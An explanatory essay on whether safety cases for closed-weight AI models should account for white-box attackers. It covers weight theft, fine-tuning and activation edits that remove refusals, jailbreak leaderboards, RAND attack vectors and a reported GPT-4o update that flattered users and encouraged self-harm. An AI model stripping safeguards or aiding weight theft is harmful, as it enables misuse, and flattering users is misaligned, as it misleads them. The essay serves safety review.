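# Should safety cases for closed-weight AI models account for white-box attackers?

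## Safety cases, closed weights and white-box access

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators, oil companies and air forces have written them for decades, and AI developers are starting to use the method for their most capable models. Most of those models are closed-weight, meaning that only the developer and its hosts hold the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface (API). A safety case for such a model usually covers attackers who send prompts. People disagree about whether it should also cover white-box attackers, who can read or change the weights or the signals inside the model.

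Most current third-party evaluations are black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), meaning that the tester can query a model and read its outputs but cannot look inside. This fits the usual choice to leave white-box attackers out of safety cases. But an attacker who copied the weights could look inside the model. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they also cited research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. People who give more weight to the lack of confirmed thefts will see white-box attackers as a distraction from jailbreaks, the specially worded prompts that get past models' refusals every day. Those more worried about data-centre security will think that a safety case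 covering only prompts leaves out the worst outcome.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), enough fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can undo the safeguards of any model. A developer who accounts for white-box attackers may therefore end up with a safety case that looks weaker, even though the model is the same.

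### Weights, activations and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. In simplified form, each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes

*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

where *f* is a fixed function and *W* and *b* hold numbers that the model learned in training. Strictly speaking *W* and *b* are both parameters, but people usually call all of them the weights. They stay the same from one user to the next. The result *h* is a set of activations, the intermediate signals that the network computes afresh for each prompt and passes on to the next layer.

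An attacker can change either *W* or *h*. A change to *W* is permanent, while a change to *h* affects only the current run, though an attacker with the right access can repeat it on every run. Changing *h* is called an activation-level attack, and it aims to stop trained refusals from working without changing *W*. Gradients make both methods easier because they show how a small change to each number would shift the model's output.

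A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some stage of training. A model learns most of what it knows before post-training, when developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A checkpoint from before post-training therefore has that knowledge but not the refusals. Developers also make helpful-only models, which they train to answer every request. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators use these models to estimate how dangerous a model could be at most. An attacker who obtains either kind of model does not need to remove its refusals.

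### What a safety case consists of

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given ...". This standard definition comes from UK Defence Standard 00-56 and is reproduced in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance.

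A safety case consists of claims, argument and evidence. In a short example from the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the claim is that aircrew are competent to carry out a defined task. The argument is that they have qualified for it, fly often enough to stay in practice, and are periodically reassessed. The evidence includes course reports, instructors' certificates, logbooks and proof that supervisors check the logbooks every month. Readers need the argument to see why the logbooks matter, but it is only an assertion without evidence such as the logbooks.

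Safety cases spread through British industry after the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 replaced detailed rules with general goals. The 1988 explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people, led to safety case regulations for offshore installations in 1992. The operator carries the burden of proof. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who reviewed the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, compared a safety case to a case in court, except that nobody presumes the activity innocent. So if a safety case omits white-box attackers, the reader is not entitled to assume that they pose no danger.

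AI developers do not yet claim to meet this standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

The dispute about white-box attackers begins with the last words of the definition, "in a given environment". Tim Kelly, the safety engineer whose work the aviation manual relies on most, held that nobody can argue for safety without considering the context of use. In the aircrew example, flying with night-vision equipment might require extra training, so a safety claim about daytime flights would not cover it. The Military Aviation Authority therefore advises owners to re-examine the argument whenever a system moves to a new environment. A closed model copied to a thief's servers is also in a new environment.

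A developer could reply that the safety case never covered stolen weights, just as nobody expects an airline's safety documents to cover hijackers. The strength of this reply depends on the case's top-level claim. "Our service is safe to use" is about the hosted product, so it arguably doesn't cover theft. But "This model will not help anyone build a biological weapon" applies to every copy of the model, including a stolen one.

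### Four degrees of access

Researchers usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they disagree on what grey-box means. Charnock and colleagues use it for a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to each word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model and holds its logs and system prompts but none of its internals. A safety case is clearer if it orders access by what the attacker can do.

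At the lowest degree of access, the attacker can only send prompts and see what comes back. Members of the public have this access through a chatbot, and programmers have it through an ordinary API. Every request passes through the host's machines.

The next degree of access is a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train a closed model further on their own data. The host runs the training, and the customer uses the altered model without receiving its weights. Bengio and colleagues place this one step above ordinary API access on their scale of openness, and note that people often still call such models closed. The customer is still changing the weights, though without seeing them. Charnock and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune as part of white-box access, so a safety case misdescribes these customers if it treats them as if they could only prompt the model.

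Third, employees, contractors and sometimes invited evaluators may be able to use internal tools to query helpful-only models, record or edit activations, or start training runs. The scale in the *International AI Safety Report* doesn't include these tools because it describes what developers share with outsiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) names people with such privileged access as a separate threat because they could misuse a model or smuggle it out. But people don't need a copy of a model to work with its internals. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which evaluators use some white-box tools through an API while the developer keeps the parameters and can record what the evaluators do.

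At the highest degree of white-box access, the attacker has the weights and hardware that can run them. No host can see the attacker's requests, limit their number or end the session. A thief may lack the training data and training code, but the weights are enough to retrain the model or alter its activations.

### Built-in and external safeguards

How much each degree of access matters depends on where the safeguards are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, distinguishes safeguards built into the model from those in the system around it. The main built-in safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers would also like to delete dangerous knowledge from the model, which Shah and colleagues say has "remained elusive".

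External safeguards are those the host runs around the model: classifiers that screen prompts and answers, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. Monitors that read the model's activations are also external, because they are separate software and whoever runs the model decides whether to switch them on.

A company that hosts a model can also withdraw a version that turns out to be harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published for download. OpenAI cannot recall those copies, and it could not recall a stolen copy of a closed model either.

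| Degree of access | Built-in safeguards | External safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | In place, though jailbreaks may get past them | In place |
| Fine-tuning API | In place at first; the customer's training can weaken them | In place; the host can also screen the training data |
| Internal tools | Missing from helpful-only models; open to change where a tool reaches weights or activations | Depends on what the developer applies to internal use |
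| Full possession of the weights | In the copied file, but open to removal | Gone |

The dispute arises from the bottom row, where a thief runs the model elsewhere. The thief avoids every external safeguard without having to defeat any, so only the built-in ones remain to be removed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that such a thief could strip those as well and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale. Bengio and colleagues compare the result to an open-weight release, but potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer who plans to publish weights can prepare by filtering the training data or by attacking the model's refusals before release. The developer of a closed model may have done neither, having expected to rely largely on external safeguards. Closed models are also more capable on average, so a thief would probably get a better model than those available to download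 for free.

At the lower degrees of access, external safeguards still add protection that refusals alone cannot give, and developers can improve them without retraining the model. But a safety case goes wrong when it uses test results for the full set of safeguards to support a claim about the model wherever it runs.

### Three ways to account for a white-box attacker

People who agree that a safety case should "account for" white-box attackers may still want quite different things from it. A rough formula helps to separate them. For a given group of attackers, the expected harm is about

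(chance that they get access) × (chance that they then defeat the safeguards) × (harm they do with the stripped model)

where a stripped model is one whose safeguards someone has removed or switched off. A safety case can try to show that any one of these factors is small, and the later sections test each attempt.

The first option is to argue that attackers will not get white-box access. The evidence for this covers who can copy the weights, which machines hold them, and how capable a thief the defences could stop, for which RAND, a US research organisation, has a five-level scale. Shah and colleagues, for instance, want to limit how many people can access the weights without anyone else's approval. If this argument works, the external safeguards remain useful, because nobody can steal the model and run it without them. But the argument is only as strong as the security, and Bengio and colleagues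 expect some of the missing measures, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years.

Alternatively, a developer can argue that the safeguards would hold even if attackers did get in. Only safeguards built into the model would still apply to someone who has the weights. Shah and colleagues describe a "red teamed" safety case, in which testers attack the protections and the developer argues from how hard the attack was. To make up for a real attacker's greater effort, they would give the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections and looser thresholds. Neither example involves handing over the weights, so a red-teamed case can be thorough and still contain no evidence about tampering. Casper and colleagues think that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous, so even a developer with such evidence would have to show how much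 time, money and skill an attacker would need.

The remaining argument is that a model stripped of its safeguards would do little harm. Shah and colleagues call this an "inability" safety case, in which tests show that the model lacks the capability to cause harm. This is the strongest of the three arguments when it is true, because it doesn't depend on keeping the weights secure or on the model refusing requests. But the developer must test the model with its safeguards off and allow for attackers who train new abilities into it. The argument is also getting harder to make. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

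A developer can use different arguments for different attackers, and sometimes has to. For example, a developer that sells fine-tuning cannot argue that its customers are unable to change the weights, because fine-tuning changes them.

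## Finding what a safety case assumes about access

A safety case may assume that attackers can only send prompts without stating this outright. The assumption can sit in a definition, in the choice of testers or in one line of evidence, so a reviewer has to read the whole argument to find it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is good to practise on because it sets out a complete argument for an imaginary developer. Three of its six authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

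The developer offers an AI assistant through an API. Without safeguards, the assistant would give real help to someone planning large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue inability. It has to show that its safeguards keep the risk low. The top-level claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a threshold *T*. Three claims support it:

- **C1:** The assistant can raise that risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
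- **C2:** While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own procedures, this help will not push the risk above *T*.
- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the assistant is on offer.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Most of the paper is about C2. The developer trains the assistant to refuse, checks customers' identities, screens prompts and answers with classifiers, bans accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and every 24 hours patches the jailbreaks it has learned of.

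To test these safeguards, specialists write a set of harmful requests like those a misuser would make. A red team, whose job is to break the safeguards, then tries to get answers. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a safeguard-evasion curve, which plots requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. Constant bans would disrupt the test, so the developer lets red-teamers keep their accounts and adds a time penalty for every ban they would have received. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves into one estimate, *E*(*r*), of the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

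An "uplift model" converts this time into risk. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world with no assistant. The difference is the uplift.

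Safeguards affect the result by slowing people down. If *p*(*t*) is now the chance of success with an unprotected assistant and *s*(*t*) the chance with a safeguarded one, then

*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(*r*/*Q*)

where *Q* is the number of requests a novice makes per day when nothing stands in the way. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day. With an unprotected assistant that takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches on day 80 the point they would otherwise have reached on day 20, and many novices will have given up by then. Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and most of its inputs are expert judgements.

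They also simulate a sudden failure, in which someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request and the assistant behaves from then on as if it had no safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross *T*, because a novice's project takes a long time. The risk therefore stays below the threshold if the developer responds within one month. A developer that cannot repair the safeguards can restrict access to the assistant.

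### Where the access assumption sits

*E*(*r*) measures time spent getting past safeguards on the developer's own service. Clymer and colleagues say in their introduction that they focus on protections for assistant APIs, and they design the test to match. Red-teamers may submit any input they like and need at least as much access as a novice would have. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice has an account but not the weights, so a red team without the weights meets the access requirement.

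This is a reasonable way to test C2, which concerns novices using a service whose safeguards work. C3 covers any attack that removes the safeguards. Its only evidence is the developer's promise to keep testing and to correct problems within a month, and a one-sentence claim that no actor outside the developer "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". That claim does not cover anyone inside the developer, and Clymer and colleagues offer no security measures, tests or expert opinion to support it, though they cite expert assessment for several other claims.

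A thief who copies the weights makes C3 false for that copy, even though every safeguard on the API keeps running. Refusal training is the only listed safeguard that remains in the copy, and the copy receives no further patches. On the API, evading safeguards tends to take more time as the requests add up, since the developer bans accounts and patches jailbreaks. A thief only has to steal the weights and strip out the refusals once. Anyone who later receives the stripped model needs almost no effort to evade safeguards, so *E*(*r*) is close to zero and *s*(*t*) becomes *p*(*t*). The risk from people who have the copy and the hardware to run it therefore returns to the level that made safeguards necessary.

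The plan for correcting problems also fails, because its last resort is to restrict access, and nobody can restrict access to a stolen copy. In the simulation, risk rises to a new plateau after a universal jailbreak, and it could stay there if the model has been stolen.

The sentence about motivation is more plausible if it refers only to people who want to help novices cause mass harm. Few of them could break into a leading AI company. But thieves can have other motives. *AI Security Priorities* describes adversaries who could erase years of a rival country's technological advantage by stealing weights. Such a thief might strip the safeguards just to make the model more useful, or might fail to keep the copy secure. As for capability, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments. A reviewer of their safety cases would have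 little reason to accept C3.

Whether C1 also fails depends on the thief. If the thief publishes the weights and novices use them as the developer foresaw, C1 still holds. But a group able to steal from a well-defended company is more capable than a lone novice with less than $30,000. It may employ specialists, train the model further, and follow routes to harm that the developer ruled out as too hard for beginners. C1 could still hold if skilled groups gain little from the model because they already know what it could tell them. The developer would have to argue that separately, since evidence about novices does not establish it.

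C2 stays true after a theft only because it is conditional on the safeguards being in place. Whether C0 also stays true depends on its wording, and Clymer and colleagues word it in two ways. In one version, the assistant does not pose too much risk "given safeguards", which would remain true after a theft. The other version omits that phrase, so a theft could make it false. Developers who borrow the template should choose between the two deliberately.

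The appendices also leave out theft and insiders. They cover patching, types of safeguard, possible adjustments to the case, the red team, code for the simulation and the choice of harmful requests. The closest the paper comes to discussing an insider is a passage on data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model behaves differently after release. Clymer and colleagues again rely on motive, dismissing this threat because nobody able to carry it out would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens.

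The method could account for theft, though. Red-teamers cannot break the law to get past identity checks, so the developer asks experts to adjust the red-teaming results for illegal methods. The developer could also ask security experts to adjust them for stolen weights.

### Which arguments survive the loss of the weights

Clymer and colleagues built their example on the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a five-step guide from February 2025. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The guide includes "access safeguards", which keep threat actors from reaching the system at all, but the institute writes that it "does not cover security safeguards to prevent model theft".

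The institute also recommends that developers name the threat actors they considered and any assumptions they made. A developer that follows this advice would write down its assumption about access in the first step. One that starts from the worked example could miss this assumption, because Clymer and colleagues do not repeat the exclusion. The institute does not repeat it either in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, its summary of their paper.

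*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) presents this assumption as a fact about closed models. According to the paper, attacks that modify weights or internal states "apply exclusively to open-weight models", because users of closed models cannot reach either. That is roughly right about users, apart from fine-tuning APIs, but an attacker who steals the weights can reach both.

Google DeepMind's safety paper deals with theft more directly. Shah and colleagues list three ways to reach a model's dangerous capabilities: the ordinary API, a fine-tuning API, and avoiding APIs altogether, for example by stealing the weights. They want red-teaming to cover all three, and they include security for the weights among the components of a misuse safety case. In their red-teaming procedure, testers pick an assumption that the safety case depends on, look for ways to make it fail, and ask whether the case is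 still adequate. Their example is the assumption that classifiers will catch questions about biological weapons. Testers could apply the procedure equally well to the assumption that nobody outside the company can copy the weights.

Unless the model has had tamper-resistant training, only one of the paper's two kinds of misuse argument, inability, can still hold after the weights are stolen. Shah and colleagues recommend testing the model with its safeguards off and putting about as much effort into drawing out its capabilities as a motivated attacker would, though they admit that it is unclear how much effort is enough. In one study they cite, researchers improved a model's performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. An inability argument can also stop holding over time, because a thief can keep the weights for years and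 try techniques invented after the developer ran its tests.

After a theft, an argument from mitigations depends entirely on the model's built-in safeguards. Measures that make society harder to harm, such as patching critical infrastructure or detecting outbreaks earlier, work equally well against a hosted model and a stolen one. In the uplift model, they would lower the damage *D* or the chance of success *p*(*t*). Clymer and colleagues leave them out of their example, and a developer cannot put most of them in place alone. If a model has dangerous capabilities and its built-in safeguards are easy to remove, a conventional misuse case has very little support once the weights are stolen.

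### What public safeguard tests measure

Recent public tests mostly provide evidence for claims like C2. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, launched a leaderboard that ranks closed models by how well they resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports the first results, which cover five threat areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It defines a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area.

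Of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 that an expert assembled, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. In biology, however, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

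For models in which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they are 95% confident that an attacker using their approach would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists. That minimum is less than half the budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example. The real cost could be far higher, but the leaderboard alone does not show that the best-defended models are beyond a novice's means. The figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost.

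Under the leaderboard's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a model should resist readily available jailbreaks by using defences that other companies already run. Timm and colleagues present this as a minimum and write that a full safety case also needs deep risk modelling and a comprehensive approach to security. Their tests leave out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, attacks that use its internals, and models working as agents. The tests also don't measure whether the harmful answers were accurate or would have helped anyone. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

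These scores are all for hosted systems. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and several of the layers they recommend, such as input and output filters, are external safeguards. The leaderboard therefore cannot show whether a stolen copy of Claude Fable 5 would be any harder to misuse than a stolen copy of Grok 4.5.

The results do bear on who would bother to steal a model. FAR.AI subtitled its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", since attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Someone who can get help with a chemical weapon from a hosted model for a few hundred dollars has little reason to break into a data centre. For misuse, theft is most worthwhile when a model is unusually capable and its hosted safeguards hold. So the developers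 whose models best resist jailbreaks may have the most reason to worry about theft of their weights.

Tests of newer models have the same limit. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on 1 December that includes a test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. Such figures can support a claim about customers who send prompts, but a reviewer should not accept them as evidence about a stolen model.

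### A test for reviewers

A reviewer can check any safety case by asking one question of each claim: does it become false if the attacker holds the weights?

A reviewer can look for assumptions about access by replacing "the assistant" or "the system" in a safety case's claims with "a copy of the model on the attacker's computer". For example, Clymer and colleagues claim that the safeguards in their tests are a conservative stand-in for the ones in deployment. That is false of the copy, which has no classifiers or account bans. They also claim that their red-teamers are more competent than novices. That remains true, but it no longer supports the safety case if the attacker is not a novice. The reviewer should cross out claims that have become false or irrelevant, and conditional claims whose conditions no longer hold.

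If the top-level claim still follows from what is left, the case holds even if the weights are stolen. If it does not, the reviewer should look for a claim that the attacker will not get the weights, backed by evidence that specifies which kinds of thief and insider it covers. If the case has no such claim, the developer should either add one or limit the top-level claim to the hosted service and state that it does not cover theft.

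## Weight theft and leaked checkpoints

A developer that claims attackers will not get the weights has to say which attackers it means, because defences that stop a hobbyist may not stop an intelligence agency. Researchers often borrow their terms for describing attackers from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sets out how thieves might reach a model, how capable different thieves are, and what it would take to stop them. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials and security staff at leading AI companies.

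### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to copying the weights. It kept a method on the list if it found evidence that someone had used it against a real system. It also kept a few that experts considered new but likely, or that several experts said attackers had used in secret. The vectors fall into nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
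|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor that someone built into a security product |
| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
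| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from the hardware |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Some of these methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strength in one category also doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company could fix every flaw in its software and still lose the weights because someone left a copy on a poorly protected server.

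The experts also scored how feasible each vector was for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are for a victim with only basic security, so they make theft look easier than it would be at a well-defended lab, and an attack counts as successful even if it only gets the thief closer to the weights. For these reasons, the scores shouldn't be read as the chance of losing a model. They are more useful for showing what a company may have overlooked. Eight vectors are probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against them.

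### Attackers from OC1 to OC5

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each level is defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and attackers at that level can do everything that those at lower levels can. The attackers in the last column are examples.

| Level | Roughly comparable to | Budget | A concrete attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who runs a scanning tool against thousands of companies and happens to hit an AI developer |
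| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker who looks for cloud passwords that a developer's staff have exposed by mistake |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | A ransomware gang that wants to copy the weights and demand payment |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and state support, for a year | Up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency running one of its routine operations |
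| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | A leading cyber power that has made one particular model a top national priority |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have far less money than a criminal gang but already have access. RAND groups insiders and criminal gangs together because defending against each takes a similar investment.

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so a developer that can stop most intelligence agencies may still be far from able to stop the best one when stealing the model is a top priority.

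### What "secure at level N" claims

Security levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each level's number matches the category of attacker it should stop. An SL3 system, for example, "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers. The wording gets weaker at the higher levels. SL4 should stop *most* standard operations by leading state-backed groups, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority operations.

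A developer that says its weights are secure at SL3 is therefore claiming that a criminal gang or a disloyal employee would probably fail to steal them. That claim does not extend to intelligence agencies. If the safety case's top-level claim covers every copy of the model, the developer needs a further argument about those agencies, perhaps that no state wants this model enough to mount an OC4 operation.

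It also matters how many attackers try. If each operation succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a company's defences stop 95% of OC4 operations and 20 such operations target it while the model is worth stealing, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. These numbers are made up, and real attempts aren't independent, since a company that detects one attack can prepare for the next. But RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year, so a safety case that covers only one attempt could badly understate the risk.

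RAND also estimates the minimum measures required for each level, which it calls a benchmark. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and regular software updates. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops, and outsiders review the security. At SL3, people can work with the weights only through software that makes copying harder. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, including limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except where the company needs them to serve customers. The required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

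A developer can meet a benchmark without meeting the security level's definition, because the definition depends on whether thieves would fail. RAND presents the benchmarks as a starting point, not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A reviewer should therefore expect a claim of SL4 to rest on more evidence than a list of installed measures. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

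### The record of leaks and thefts

In the best-known early leaks, outsiders already had the weights, and no one broke into the developer's servers. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had shared them with outside researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that one of its models had leaked. RAND counts these leaks as one known case, and arguably two, in which the public irreversibly gained access to one of the most capable models of its time. They show that sharing weights is risky, but they provide little evidence about how well a developer can protect weights it doesn't share.

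In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, but is not reported to have reached the model weights. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the company told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public, who learned of the breach the following year, because it believed that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker had no government ties.

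As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft. At least one incident since then has involved weights, though not those of a leading developer. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other businesses, disclosed two breaches in October 2026. In the second, intruders went through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines and reached customers' billing records, datasets and other AI-related data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's updated notice, adds that the data included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data.

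The thieves probably weren't after the weights. Fireworks linked the breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal login credentials for AI services and resell the access. Greig cites investigators at Google and Mandiant, a security firm, who saw such attacks run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Access to a hosted model is more convenient for these criminals than the weights, because the victim pays for the computing. But the incident shows that ordinary criminals can come across weights while looking for something else.

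How reassuring is it that nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model? That depends on how likely such a theft would be to come out. If *d* is the chance that a theft would be public by now, then hearing of none changes the odds that one has happened as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − *d*)

Take someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a certain model has been stolen. If thefts become public 90% of the time, the lack of news should bring this down to about 1%. If they become public only 20% of the time, it should fall only to about 8%. (These figures are illustrative too.)

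A gang that demands a ransom or posts the weights online is likely to be noticed. An intelligence agency has strong reasons to keep a theft secret, and several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of reported thefts is therefore decent evidence that gangs of this kind have not stolen weights, but weak evidence that intelligence agencies have not. Developers who cite it in a safety case should specify which kind of thief they mean.

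### Access to Claude Mythos without the weights

An incident in April 2026 shows why a reviewer should ask exactly what an intruder obtained. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but restricted it to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group on a private Discord channel gained access on the day of the announcement. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, and they appear to have had help from someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors.

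*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and an article in The Next Web both describe people using the model, and neither mentions copied weights. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access extended further. Based on these two articles, the group reached a restricted interface and did not hold the weights, although the first article's title could suggest that it had obtained a copy.

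In that case the group was sending prompts to a model that someone else hosted, so Anthropic or its vendor could still monitor the requests and shut off access. They may not have been monitoring this environment properly, since the group reportedly used the model for about two weeks before Bloomberg published its story.

The incident still matters for a safety case. A developer might argue that a dangerous model is safe because only vetted defenders can use it, but unvetted people could use Mythos from the first day. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group got in. To take the weights, an intruder would also have needed a way to get from the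 vendor's interface to the machines that store them.

Attackers can also imitate a model through its ordinary interface by distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of prompts and training their own model to give similar answers. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based companies had done this at scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors, but distillation gives an attacker access only to the imitation's internals. The imitation has its own weights and activations, so an activation-level attack that works on it may not work on the original. The imitation may still be dangerous, because it can pick up some of the original's skills and its owner decides whether it refuses anything. A safety case should treat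 distillation as a misuse of prompt access, which the host can try to detect and block, and should assess how much dangerous capability the answers would pass on.

### Why it matters which checkpoint a thief gets

Developers have more than one set of weights to protect. They save checkpoints throughout training so that a crash does not erase weeks of work, and researchers keep others to study or build on. A safety case usually has test results for only the released model.

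A base checkpoint, saved before post-training, has no refusals to remove. A thief would still have to train it to follow instructions, but that takes far less computing power than the original training. A checkpoint from partway through post-training may refuse some requests, though probably nobody has tested how reliably. A helpful-only model is the most convenient for a thief because it already follows instructions.

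In the rough formula for expected harm, the chance of defeating the safeguards is already 1 for a helpful-only checkpoint. Making the released model's refusals hard to remove would not protect a helpful-only version on the same servers. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data from the start helps with every checkpoint, because none of them was trained on it. A checkpoint from early in training is also less capable.

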